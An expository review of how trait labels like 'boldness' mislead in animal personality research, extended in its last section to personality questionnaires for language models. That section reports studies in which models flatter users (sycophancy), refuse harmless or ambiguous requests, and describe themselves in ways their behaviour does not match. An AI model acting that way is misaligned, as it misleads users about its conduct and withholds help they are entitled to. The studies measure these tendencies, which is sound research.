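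A study with several tests produces many correlations, some of which may be significant by chance. Six scores give 15 pairs, and if none of the scores were related, the chance of at least one false positive would be roughly even. In *A method for exploring the structure of behavioural syndromes*, Dingemanse, Dochtermann and Wright (2010) described the shortcomings of pairwise correlations and principal component analysis and proposed a formal statistical framework to replace them. Carter and colleagues cite the paper for structural equation modelling, in which researchers specify beforehand which unobserved traits influence which scores, then test that model against the data. Dochtermann and Jenkins had used this approach in 2007 to compare several possible structures for the behaviour of kangaroo rats, drawn from the literature and the species' natural history.

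*Using network analysis to study behavioural phenotypes* (2016) describes a 2014 proposal by Araya-Ajoy and Dingemanse that an animal's behaviour reflects several latent variables, or unobserved traits, which they called behavioural characters. Each character causes several behaviours to vary together, both between individuals and within individuals over time.

A test of whether one trait underlies several scores goes through these steps:

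1. The researchers test each animal repeatedly and estimate the among-individual correlations, so that momentary fluctuations do not distort the result.
2. They write each score as the trait multiplied by a number, called a loading, plus a remainder that belongs to that score alone.
3. They work out what this implies. If the trait is the only thing the scores share, the correlation between any two scores equals the product of their loadings.
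4. They find the loadings that bring the implied correlations as close as possible to the observed ones.
5. They do the same for rival models, such as one with two traits, and compare the fits, with a penalty for each extra adjustable number.

Suppose a team has four scores, two from tests of risk (A and B) and two from tests of novelty (C and D). A correlates with B at 0.49, C correlates with D at 0.49, and all the other correlations are 0.20. If one trait produced all four scores, the A–B correlation times the C–D correlation would equal the A–C correlation times the B–D correlation, because both products would equal the product of all four loadings. The products are actually 0.24 and 0.04, so with a large enough sample, the team could reject the one-trait model whatever the loadings were.

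A two-trait model fits these correlations exactly if every loading is 0.7 and the traits correlate at 0.41, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.41 is about 0.20. If the team had called all four scores "boldness", the model would have revealed a jingle fallacy. It could also reveal a jangle fallacy if the two traits correlated at close to 1.

Real data often don't show clearly how many traits a test measures. *Exploring links between personality traits and their social and non-social environments* (2022) describes a test in which wild poison frogs responded to a calling intruder. The four scores included how long a frog took to turn towards the intruder and how fast it got there. A model with one trait, "aggressiveness", fitted best, but a two-trait model was only 1.7 points behind on the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity. Differences of less than about 2 are usually too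 small to choose between models. The single trait also left much of the variation in the scores unexplained.

Even if the one-trait model had clearly been the best, some of what the four scores had in common could be method variance, because they all came from the same test. The frogs' novel-environment test also shows how one test can reflect several traits. The best model had two correlated traits. One accounted for how far the frogs moved, how often they jumped and how many areas they visited, and the other for how long they stayed in the shelter and whether they entered a box.

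Another objection is that scores can correlate without reflecting a shared trait. *Data from: The EGA+GNM framework* (2018), a description of a dataset on behavioural syndromes, points out that factor analysis does not account for direct effects of one behaviour on another. For example, a fish that leaves its shelter early has more time to swim around the arena, so its emergence and exploration scores may rise together because the trial has a fixed length. A latent-variable model would attribute this correlation to a common trait. The dataset description argues for modelling common causes and direct effects together, while other researchers represent behaviours as a network in which each one is linked to those it correlates with.

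Validation results may also apply only to the population tested. *Personality Traits and Behavioral Syndromes in Differently Urbanized Populations of House Sparrows* (2012) used structural equation models to compare urban and rural birds. The best-supported model linked all four traits studied in the rural sparrows, but only three in the urban sparrows, where neophobia towards food was separate. A team that had validated its tests on rural birds would have been wrong to assume that the same scores were linked in urban birds.

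### Giving traits narrower names

Renaming traits takes much less work than validating tests. In *Novelty at second glance*, Takola and colleagues proposed more specific names for responses to new objects, but the names differ between two versions of the abstract. In the version in the German repository OpenAgrar, they recommend "object-neophobia" for tests near resources such as food and "object-neophilia" for tests in a neutral setting. In the version in Bielefeld University's catalogue, they recommend a single label, "object neophobia/neophilia", for all responses to new objects. The catalogue entry also links to a preprint, so the single label is probably the preprint's wording, which the published article replaced with the two names.

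With separate names, a bird that stays away from an object in an empty cage scores low on object neophilia, which suggests a lack of interest, although the bird may be frightened. The joint label does not imply either interest or fear, but it gives the same name to a hungry bird's delay in approaching food beside a new object and a well-fed bird's visit to a toy. The separate names are more informative if the presence of food makes avoidance the main influence on the score.

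The name "object neophobia" prevents several of the jingle fallacies that "boldness" allows. Nobody would pool object neophobia with the time a fish takes to leave a shelter, or assume that it predicts a baboon's response to a snake. The urban sparrows are also a reason to separate object neophobia from food neophobia. But narrow names cannot prevent every jingle fallacy. Tests using the ball that chipmunks pushed aside and the wool socks that delayed them would both count as tests of responses to objects, although the socks may have resembled a predator.

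Narrow names increase the risk of jangle fallacies, as Carter and colleagues warned, but a jangle is easier to correct than a jingle. A reviewer can combine earlier results if a later study shows that two narrowly named scores measure one trait, whereas anyone who wants to separate several kinds of "boldness" that a reviewer has already averaged has to go back to each methods section. Narrow names are therefore preferable when nobody has validated the tests. However, ecologists usually want to know about a broader trait, and they cannot infer from "object neophobia" how an animal will respond to anything except an object. Researchers could meet both needs by reporting the measurement under its own name and presenting the trait as a hypothesis, for example "emergence latency, a possible measure of boldness".

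### Do researchers agree on basic terms?

New names help only if researchers adopt them and use them in the same way. *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* (Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä), an earlier version of *Terminology use in animal personality research*, analysed questionnaires that 430 researchers completed in early 2020 and reviewed 88 articles from 2015 to 2019. The questionnaire covered more basic terms than "boldness", but the study still found little agreement.

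In one survey, only 43.5% of respondents chose the most popular of five definitions of animal personality, which was consistent differences between individuals across time or contexts. Asked what personality means biologically, 47% chose differences in individuals' average behaviour, while another 39% chose both these differences and limited flexibility within each individual. These are separate claims, because animals can differ in their average behaviour even if each is highly flexible.

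Repeatability caused similar confusion. Among respondents, 43% thought it measured differences between individuals' averages, 17% thought it measured flexibility and 22% thought it measured both. Of the articles that interpreted it clearly, 70% treated it as reflecting both.

This disagreement can change a study's conclusions. Suppose the variance among individuals is 30 in two groups of fish, while the variance within individuals is 70 in one group and 30 in the other. Repeatability is 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second, although individuals differ from one another equally in both. A reader needs both variances to see this, but only 31% of the articles reported them. Only a third of respondents to the questionnaire chose the answer that a higher repeatability in one group does not show which kind of variation differs between the groups.

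Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues could not measure whether usage had become clearer, because they had no earlier survey to compare with. But the articles they reviewed were published at least eight years after Réale and colleagues proposed their five categories and at least two years after Carter and colleagues' review, so these efforts had not produced a common language. The questionnaire covered "animal personality" and "repeatability", so it provides only indirect evidence on trait names. A few respondents also criticised the wording of the questions, and some of the disagreement may come from different readings of them.

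The naming problem appears to persist in more recent work. *Social vocalizations indicate behavioural type in Glossophagine bats* (2025) gives a different name to the main score from each of its three tests and interprets the correlations between scores as an "Exploration–Proactiveness" syndrome and an "Exploration–Boldness" syndrome.

Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues suggest describing exactly what a study has estimated, using statistical terms such as "among-individual variation". An author who reports among-individual variation in emergence latency makes no claim about boldness, so nobody can pool the result with another study's merely because both are labelled "boldness".

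### Comparing patterns without naming traits

White, Pascall and Wilson (2019) take the idea of dropping labels further in *Towards a comparative approach to the structure of animal personality variation*. They compared how behaviours varied together in seven species of small freshwater fish, using 5,109 open-field trials on 1,479 fish. They tested 26 to 831 fish per species, each in about four to six trials on average, at least two days apart.

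In each trial, researchers placed a fish in a bare tank lit from below and filmed it from above, usually for four and a half minutes. Software measured how far it swam, how much of the time it was moving, how much of the tank it covered and how long it spent in the middle. All four measures were repeatable in all seven species, with a median repeatability of 0.37.

For each species, the team then estimated the main axis of lasting differences, the combination of measures along which individuals differed most. If the open field test measures boldness, bold fish should swim further, move more, cover more of the tank and spend more time in the middle, so all four measures should increase together along this axis. They did so in only three species.

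| Species | Main axis of differences between individuals | The team's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sheepshead swordtail, black-barred limia, common platy | All four measures increase together | Shy–bold |
| Green swordtail, guppy | Distance and movement increase as area covered and time in the middle decrease | Stress response |
| Zebrafish, red-tailed splitfin | Distance, movement and area covered increase as time in the middle decreases | No obvious name |

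Some guppies and green swordtails raced along the walls, apparently looking for a way out, so they swam a long way without covering much of the tank. If a researcher had measured only distance, these fish would have looked bold.

The team compared main axes by the angle between them, from 0 degrees for identical axes to 90 for unrelated ones. The axes of the sheepshead swordtail and the green swordtail, which belong to the same genus, were 89 degrees apart, but that estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 34 to 90 degrees. Many of the other estimates are no more precise, so the division into three groups is tentative. Even so, the study gives little reason to expect that a test validated as a measure of boldness in one fish species will measure it in related species.

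The species looked more alike when the team considered the first two axes together. In each species, these axes define a plane that contains 88% to 99% of the lasting variation between individuals. One possible explanation is that fish in all of these species differ in both boldness and stress response, but boldness varies more in some species and stress response in others. That would give the species different main axes but similar planes.

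The team measured the difference between planes on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (completely unrelated), and the pairs of species scored between 0.009 and 0.567. The species are less similar than these scores suggest, because with only four measures, two random planes would score 1 on average, and 0.567 is more than halfway to that average. All of the zebrafish's intervals extend beyond 1, so its plane may be no more similar to the others than a random one. The evidence of similarity is stronger for the other six species, where no interval extends beyond 0.8.

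Some of the similarity may also come from how the measurements were made. The software calculated all four from the same track, and a fish of any species that spends more time moving will usually swim further. Dropping trait names does not remove this shared method variance. The team could test for it by adding measurements from a different kind of trial, such as one with a predator.

Dropping labels works best for comparing species or populations that have taken the same test. Researchers who never use a name to decide which results belong together cannot commit either fallacy, and they can still study evolution. For example, White, Pascall and Wilson found that closely related species tended to have more similar planes, with a correlation of 0.32 between evolutionary distance and difference in plane (interval 0.02 to 0.57). They called this result preliminary because it comes from only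 seven species.

Comparing patterns works less well for older studies, because few of them used the same test, took several measurements or repeated their trials. It also postpones the question of what the behaviour means. The team still used the names "shy–bold" and "stress response" to explain their axes, and ecologists who want to know why a pattern evolved will need to explain what it does for the animal. White, Pascall and Wilson themselves recommend factor analysis or structural equation models for researchers who already have a clear hypothesis about the number of traits. Comparing patterns can show that two populations differ, but researchers still need to validate their tests before they can explain the difference in terms of a trait.

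### Which of psychology's methods suit animal tests?

Psychologists have mostly looked for jingle and jangle fallacies in questionnaires, but the guideline by Lawson and Robins does not depend on questionnaire items, which animal tests lack. As Blötner summarises it, the guideline has ten criteria. They cover the definitions of two constructs, the correlation between their measures, whether the measures form one factor or two, how each construct relates to other things, and whether each measure predicts important outcomes that the other does not. Researchers also consider whether the constructs develop in the same way, share a cause or influence each other, and whether one is a temporary state and the other a lasting trait.

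An ecologist could examine whether "boldness" and "exploration" are distinct traits by testing the same animals for both and recording outcomes such as growth, dispersal and survival. Lawson and Robins call two constructs that are closely related but not identical "siblings". That category would suit many pairs of animal tests better than having to decide whether they measure one trait or two.

Lawson and Robins recommend a double-entry correlation for comparing how two measures relate to a set of outcomes. It takes account of the size of the correlations as well as their order. Suppose that boldness scores correlate with three outcomes at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while exploration scores correlate with them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The ordinary correlation between these two lists is 1. In the double-entry version, the researcher adds each list to the end of the other, and the correlation between the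 longer lists is −0.54, which shows that the two measures are not equivalently related to the outcomes.

Lawson and Robins treat a value of 0.60 or more as equivalent, but other researchers have required about 0.90. Blötner proposes a cutoff that depends on the study:

cutoff = 1 − d/t

Here t is the number of outcomes, and d is the number of outcomes whose correlations with the two measures differ significantly. With 20 outcomes and 5 differences, the cutoff is 0.75. A double-entry correlation above that would suggest a jangle fallacy.

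This formula would work badly in most animal studies. A team that tests only 30 fish may find no significant differences, which gives a cutoff of 1. No double-entry correlation can exceed 1, so the team could never report a jangle, however similar the two measures were. Finding more differences lowers the cutoff, to only 0.25 with 15 differences out of 20, which makes it easier to conclude that the measures are the same. Blötner warns that extreme cutoffs cast doubt on the choice of outcomes. In his simulations, measurement error hardly affected the double-entry correlation, but the simulations assumed reliabilities of at least 0.70, and most behavioural scores are less repeatable than that.

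His other recommendation is more useful for ecologists. Before collecting data, researchers should predict which outcomes will correlate more strongly with one measure than with the other, and decide how large a difference would matter. If boldness and exploration are distinct, for example, boldness should better predict feeding near a predator, and exploration should better predict finding a new food patch.

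Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, instead suggest recording the theory, methods, design and results of existing studies, then looking for mismatches. Studies with the same specifications but different results would point to a jingle fallacy, and those with different specifications but unexpectedly similar results to a jangle fallacy. This method needs no questionnaire items and could include older studies that did not report effect sizes.

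Hanfstingl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built such a detector. One for animal tests would need very detailed records, because two studies could match on everything in the database and still differ in lighting, hunger or the shape of the object. Populations can also differ in how their behaviours correlate, as the sparrows did, so conflicting results would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove a jingle.

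Text embeddings are the most automated of these methods and the hardest to apply to animals. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) used a language model to turn the names and items of 459 personality scales into lists of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings received similar lists. They then averaged the item lists within each scale. They treated two scales with similar names but dissimilar items as a candidate jingle fallacy, and two with dissimilar names but similar items as a candidate jangle fallacy.

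Wulff and Mata found 340 candidate jingles and 164 candidate jangles. In one candidate jingle, the names "friendliness" and "amiability" are close in meaning, but one scale's items are about irritability and the other's are about sociability. In one candidate jangle, a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale share seven items. The totals depend on thresholds that they describe as arbitrary. The method is also only moderately accurate. On data not used to train the model, its predictions correlated at about 0.63 with the actual correlations between scales, ignoring sign.

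Wulff and Mata also grouped the scales by content and chose a new name for each group. Increasing the number of names from 68 to 150 reduced the candidate jingles from 215 to 136 and raised the candidate jangles from 13 to 18. But the original scales had 254 different labels and far more fallacies of both kinds. Narrow names seem to help much more when someone matches them to the content of all the measures at once than when each research team invents its own.

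Researchers could apply embeddings directly to studies in which people who know the animals rate them on adjectives or short descriptions. For behavioural tests, they would have to embed the written procedures instead. Comparing these embeddings could help reviewers find the same measurement under different names, but could not show whether two tests measure the same trait. Beckmann and Biro's two damselfish latencies, for example, would have very similar descriptions, although the scores did not correlate.

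## Agreeableness and other personality labels in language models

Researchers have few established behavioural tests for language models, so they often borrow questionnaires written for people. They ask a model how much it agrees with statements about itself and report the answers as a trait score. One such trait is agreeableness, the Big Five personality dimension that covers cooperation, trust and avoiding conflict. These self-reports do not show that the model has a personality or any knowledge of one.

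Personality scores for language models can mislead in the same ways as a guppy's boldness score. It is also unclear what counts as the individual when testing a language model, whereas a biologist knows which guppy she is testing.

### A model, a persona or a single run

A language model is a fixed set of numerical weights that produces text in response to a prompt. One model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, and a prompt can tell it to play a character, or persona. The trait could therefore belong to the model, a persona or a single conversation.

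Recent studies differ in what they compare. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models with one another. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared personas. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) also compared personas, and repeated the comparison in each of 13 models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) varied the settings and instructions of one model at a time.

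These choices change what a correlation means. If each model counts as an individual, Contreras's correlations are between individuals, while those of Kocielnik and colleagues are within one individual, and the two kinds can differ. For example, a model may act more cautiously when given instructions that make its answers sound cautious, even if the models whose answers sound most cautious act no more cautiously than the rest.

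Whether to compare models or personas depends on the claim. A company choosing between models needs to know whether scores predict differences between models, while a developer writing characters for a role-playing app needs to know whether the scores predict differences between personas.

A single run is the weakest candidate. Contreras put each questionnaire item to the model in a new conversation, so a run was one pass through the items, and only the model and its settings linked the answers. Repeated runs mainly give a better estimate of the model's average answer. Contreras split 30 runs into two sets of 15, and the scores from the two sets correlated at 0.965 or more for every factor. If the runs were independent, the scores from a single run would have a repeatability of about 0.65 to 0.92, well above the usual value for animals. But high repeatability is much easier to achieve with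 a model, because its answers to the same prompt differ only by random sampling, while the hunger and mood of animals and people change between tests.

The number of independent models is also unclear. Contreras's 25 models came from 17 developers, with four from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two from DeepSeek. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so counting them separately is a little like counting littermates as unrelated animals. An observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about −0.40 to 0.40 with 25 independent cases, and about −0.48 to 0.48 with 17.

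Contreras checked how far the results depended on any one developer by leaving out each developer's models in turn. The correlations between self-reports and behaviour changed little, but one of the five self-report factors, verbosity, looked quite different without OpenAI's models. Models from separate developers are not necessarily independent, since those from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had nearly identical self-report profiles, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 across the five factors.

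### Can a human questionnaire measure a model?

*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2025) supports using human inventories on these models. According to Contreras's summary, the team gave two Big Five questionnaires to 18 models. In the largest models trained to follow instructions, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90. Prompting a model to adopt a persona also shifted its later writing in the expected direction.

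Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *Challenging the validity of personality tests for large language models*. Kocielnik and colleagues cite them as finding that models' answers fail tests of measurement invariance. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its items relate to the trait in the same way in every group that takes it. If it doesn't, a model and a person can both score 4 out of 5 for agreeableness even though the scores don't mean the same thing, and treating them as equivalent would be a jingle fallacy.

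An earlier paper by the same group, *Do personality tests generalize to large language models?* (2023), shows how this can happen. The researchers gave a Big Five questionnaire to three models, which often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. This tendency, called acquiescence, shifted answers by up to 1.5 points. The items also failed to form the five groups they form in people, even where the usual index of internal consistency looked acceptable.

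The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Scores can be stable, agree across questionnaires and change as expected with a persona, yet still mean something different from human scores. Agreement between two questionnaires is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity, because both ask for ratings of short statements. A lack of invariance rules out comparing models with people, but the scores may still be useful for comparing models with each other if they predict what the models do.

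Several studies had already found that language models' self-reports often do not match their behavior, but all of them used traits devised for people. The self-reports may have been uninformative, or "agreeableness" may have been the wrong word for how models differ. Contreras wrote a new questionnaire to distinguish between these explanations.

### Twenty-five models describe themselves

Contreras derived 12 provisional dimensions from behaviour that researchers already knew to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, adding unrequested detail and agreeing with users too readily. For each dimension, Contreras wrote 20 direct statements, which models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and five scenarios, in which they chose one of four responses. Each of the 25 models answered all 300 items 30 times, along with a standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire.

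A factor analysis of the direct statements produced five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors retained 100 of the 240 statements. Their internal consistency was between 0.930 and 0.974, and they were almost the same in each half of the runs. The number of factors is less certain, because Contreras's preregistered rule suggested 19 and the five-factor model fitted the second half of the data poorly by conventional standards.

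To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. One request asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that invited but did not require a bold opinion. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on five statements, one per factor. Three language models also acted as judges and rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models.

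| Factor | Meaning of a high score | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
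| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable ratings cannot fully explain this low correlation. Contreras calculated that a perfect questionnaire could have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor, given how reliable the human ratings were. People and model judges also agreed with each other fairly well, so the replies differed in ways that observers could detect.

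The mismatch between models' answers and human ratings is clearest for guardedness, because it had the most reliable human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it almost two standard deviations below the average model for guardedness, but people rated its replies slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it a little below average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

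Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction for unreliability, although the uncorrected interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity still hardly predicted the number of words in a model's replies (0.12).

The study also compared two kinds of self-report, direct statements and scenarios, written for the same dimensions. If both measured the same thing, models that scored high on one should have scored high on the other, but the correlations averaged −0.067. Five scenarios per dimension may be too few for a reliable score, which would weaken the correlations. Still, researchers using the two formats would have ranked the models in unrelated orders while reporting the same trait name.

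These results test agreeableness only indirectly. Nobody rated the replies for it, but two of the 12 dimensions, agreement with users and warmth, are close to what people mean by the word, and both are included in the average of −0.067. On the standard questionnaire, the agreeableness items had an internal consistency of only 0.631 across the 25 models. There is therefore little reason to assume that a model's "agreeableness" on a questionnaire is the same as its agreeableness in a scenario or conversation.

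All questionnaire answers and replies came from models available in early 2026, at one randomness setting and with 20 requests. More requests might reveal stronger links, but the interval for the mean makes a moderate average correlation unlikely for these models.

The model judges are also a problem, because self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with their ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had used only model judges might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Contreras suspects that the judges and the self-reports share a learned standard of how a helpful assistant sounds, which would be a form of shared method variance. Controlling for reply length and formatting did not remove the link. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between the two correlations (p = 0.042) would not be significant after correcting for tests of five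 factors.

### What "boldness" and "deference" contain

The boldness factor has little to do with boldness in animals, and none of its ten statements mentions danger. Five are about originality, such as choosing unexpected words, surprising examples or the least obvious approach. Two are about expressing tastes, and three are about correcting mistakes without apologising, speaking plainly, and adding reminders that individual situations differ. Human raters judged whether a reply "took an original approach rather than a conventional one", so "originality" would be a better name.

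Few people would pool this score with a fish's emergence latency, but some might assume that a model labelled bold takes more risks. Kocielnik and colleagues used a card game to measure risk-taking in models, but no evidence connects performance in that game to Contreras's factor.

A model scores high on the deference factor by disagreeing with its 26 statements. Some of these describe independent judgement, such as suggesting a better approach without being asked. Others describe encouraging the user, showing enthusiasm or saying "let's", so a model also gains points for deference by disagreeing with statements about warmth. The statement that most directly describes deferring to a user's chosen approach belongs to the responsiveness factor, and agreeing with it lowers the responsiveness score.

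The scoring key also suggests that acquiescence may have shaped some of the factors. Agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness statements lowers the score, even though some of them conflict. A model loses points both for agreeing that it follows instructions exactly and for agreeing that it treats them only as a starting point. A model that tended to agree with everything would score as unresponsive, undeferential and bold. Contreras accepts that acquiescence may have inflated internal consistency, but reports a gap of no more than 0.22 points between statements worded in opposite directions.

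If some factors partly measure how readily a model agrees with any statement, they would probably predict behaviour poorly. The low correlations would then reflect this questionnaire more than models' ability to describe themselves. That explanation is less convincing for guardedness, because several of its statements plainly describe refusing risky requests. It also doesn't justify the factor names, which depend on what the statements have in common.

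### Personas that give consistent answers

Zhang and colleagues found much better agreement between methods, but they studied assigned personas. They were evaluating user simulators, which are models told to imitate a human user so that developers can test chatbots. They based 75 of the personas on fictional characters and public figures from the Personality Database, a website where visitors vote on personalities. They based another 200 each on a single conversation between a real user and a chatbot.

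They measured six narrow traits, or facets, in three ways. The persona rated 18 statements about itself, chose between courses of action in 30 scenarios, and answered 18 open questions. A model judge scored the answers to the open questions. They then applied the first three of Campbell and Fiske's requirements for a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

For the 75 well-known personas, the average correlation between different measures of the same facet was 0.73. These correlations were significantly above zero in 99% of tests. In 79% of tests, they exceeded the correlations between different facets measured in different ways, and in 71% they exceeded those between different facets measured in the same way. All three requirements were met in 68% of tests. For the two sets of personas based on conversations, the average correlations were 0.69 and 0.61, and the pass rates were 75% and 63%.

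Respectfulness, the only facet of agreeableness in the study, passed every test in all three sets. Its three measures also matched an outside source reasonably well, correlating at 0.66 to 0.71 with visitors' votes on how agreeable the well-known personas were. This is the best evidence in these studies that a label related to agreeableness can keep its meaning across formats. The result does not cover the whole trait, because the study did not include the questionnaire's other two facets of agreeableness, compassion and trust.

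The three methods also differ less than their names suggest. The open questions collected the persona's account of how it had behaved rather than observing its behaviour, and the scenarios asked what it would do. All three scores came from the same model working from the same persona description. Zhang and colleagues accept that this shared source may have inflated the correlations. They rescored the open answers with two other model judges and got similar results, but Contreras's finding suggests that different judges could share a bias.

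Assigned personas have several advantages over models in a test of consistency, the first being that the persona's description can supply the answers. When the prompt listed a persona's traits, the persona's self-ratings correlated with its other answers at 0.92, compared with 0.74 when the prompt contained only samples of dialogue. A model told that its character is rude can rate the character as disrespectful and then choose the rude option in a scenario. This shows that the model can apply a description consistently, as a simulator must, but not that it has a lasting disposition of its own.

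Personas also vary more than assistants do, because a set of fictional characters can include saints and bullies, while developers train most assistants to be helpful and polite. All 25 models in Contreras's study scored between 1.01 and 1.98 for deference on the five-point scale. A range this narrow weakens correlations, as floor and ceiling effects do in animal tests.

A model without a persona has no such description in its prompt. Contreras suggests that its final stages of training teach it to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making its behaviour match. If so, the prompt shapes both a persona's self-description and its behaviour, while a default assistant's self-description and behaviour may come from partly separate effects of training.

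### When self-reports predict behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues tested another explanation for the gap, that broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people. They compared Big Five statements with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. A Big Five statement might cover whether the model is cautious in general, while a planned-behaviour question covers whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game.

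They gave 11 models four tasks. The card game measured risk-taking. A second task, modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, measured sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A third measured honesty by how well a model's stated confidence held up, and the fourth measured implicit bias. They collected about 54 observations per model under different settings and instructions.

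When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. Meta-analyses of people find a correlation of about 0.47 between intentions and behaviour. On the same three tasks, the best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07, and their intervals all included zero. For implicit bias, the correlation with the specific questions was −0.59, so a model showed more bias in the conditions where it stated a stronger intention to avoid it.

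Some of the agreement came from the conversation, because the models tended to adopt a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, after answering the specific questions about it. The gerbils' momentary state may have carried over between tests in a similar way.

The team therefore repeated the tasks in separate conversations. The correlation for honesty fell only to 0.53, but the one for sycophancy dropped from 0.47 to −0.07. Sycophantic behaviour in one set-up did not predict sycophantic behaviour in the other, with an average correlation of −0.02. When the team combined the tasks, only two of the 11 models still showed a positive link between self-reports and behaviour.

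This only partly conflicts with Contreras's result. Contreras also collected self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations, where Kocielnik and colleagues found the link weakest. Their honesty result shows that some self-reports can predict some behaviour across conversations. But it concerns variation within a model, so it does not mean that the models with the most honest self-reports behave most honestly.

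Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 personas, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the model-task combinations. But none of the nine models that had lost the link regained it, and for honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. When models were given a task to perform, personas changed their self-descriptions more reliably than their behaviour, so the persona results of Zhang and colleagues may depend on asking what a character would do.

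### Are agreeableness, sycophancy and deference one trait?

Agreeableness, sycophancy and deference could be three names for one tendency to go along with the user. Their usual definitions differ, but that does not show that the scores measure different things. Agreeableness includes trust and concern for others as well as avoiding conflict. Sycophancy usually means endorsing a user's views whether or not they are right. Deference, as Contreras uses the word, is broader and means treating the user's framing of a request as authoritative.

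Shah and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the first two. They wrote 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and tested 13 small open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Each model rated how well 40 questionnaire statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described each persona. It then played the persona and responded to 4,950 opinions from users who invited agreement. A keyword-matching program scored each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

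In nine of the 13 models, personas with higher agreeableness scores agreed with users more. The correlations in these nine ranged from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The median across all 13 was 0.42, about the same as the correlation between the gobies' boldness tests.

The exceptions have different explanations. Qwen 3 0.6B showed a ceiling effect, agreeing with everything whatever the persona. It also gave the personas very similar agreeableness scores, as did Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B, whose correlations were slightly negative. These three models may have been unable to distinguish a mediator from a critic on the questionnaire. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, did distinguish between them, but its correlation was −0.48. Its sycophancy scores hardly varied between personas, so the reversal reflects very small differences in behaviour.

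Some of the positive correlations may follow from the design. The agreeableness questionnaire includes a preference for avoiding conflict, and agreeing with someone who has asked for agreement avoids conflict. A model playing a confrontational critic will also disagree often because it is following the description. Shah and colleagues could check how much this matters by correlating sycophancy with each part of the questionnaire separately. If only the cooperation items predicted sycophancy, the result would be little evidence about the rest of agreeableness.

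A persona may also agree with a user without being sycophantic, because it shares the user's opinion and would have expressed it anyway. A control would present each opinion and its opposite to the same persona in separate conversations. A sycophantic persona would agree with both, while a persona with settled views would agree with only one. This control would serve the same purpose as the empty compartment in the stickleback study.

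Agreeableness and sycophancy do not meet the standard for a true jangle, in which two names refer to one trait. Even the highest correlation leaves about a quarter of the variance in sycophancy unexplained, and the relationship differs too much between models. An agreeableness questionnaire therefore cannot replace a sycophancy test, although the two traits are related, at least for personas in many small models.

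The result also should not be applied to models without a persona. In all nine models with a positive correlation, the average persona was less sycophantic than the model without one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 for sycophancy without a persona and averaged 0.05 with one. Agreeable personas in that model were usually more sycophantic than disagreeable ones, but almost all personas were less sycophantic than the model without one.

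The word "sycophancy" may itself be a jingle, one name for two different traits. Shah and colleagues measured agreement with opinions, while Kocielnik and colleagues measured conformity under social pressure. Neither team ran the other's test, so it is unknown whether the same models or personas would score high on both.

There is less evidence about deference. Contreras found a correlation of −0.42 between self-reported deference and agreeableness on the standard questionnaire. It was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it is far from the strong positive correlation we would expect if the two scales measured the same trait. The negative sign is unsurprising, since denying warmth raises the deference score, so it is little evidence about whether a model that gives way to users is also agreeable. Behavioural ratings cannot yet answer that question, because even the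 three model judges agreed poorly about which replies were deferential (0.32).

Shah and colleagues recommend telling agreeable personas to be supportive but to put accuracy first. The instruction can work only if a model can be warm without endorsing false claims, and they did not test whether it works. If it reduced agreement with users' mistakes without changing ratings of warmth, that result would be better evidence that agreeableness and sycophancy are separate than any of the correlations so far.

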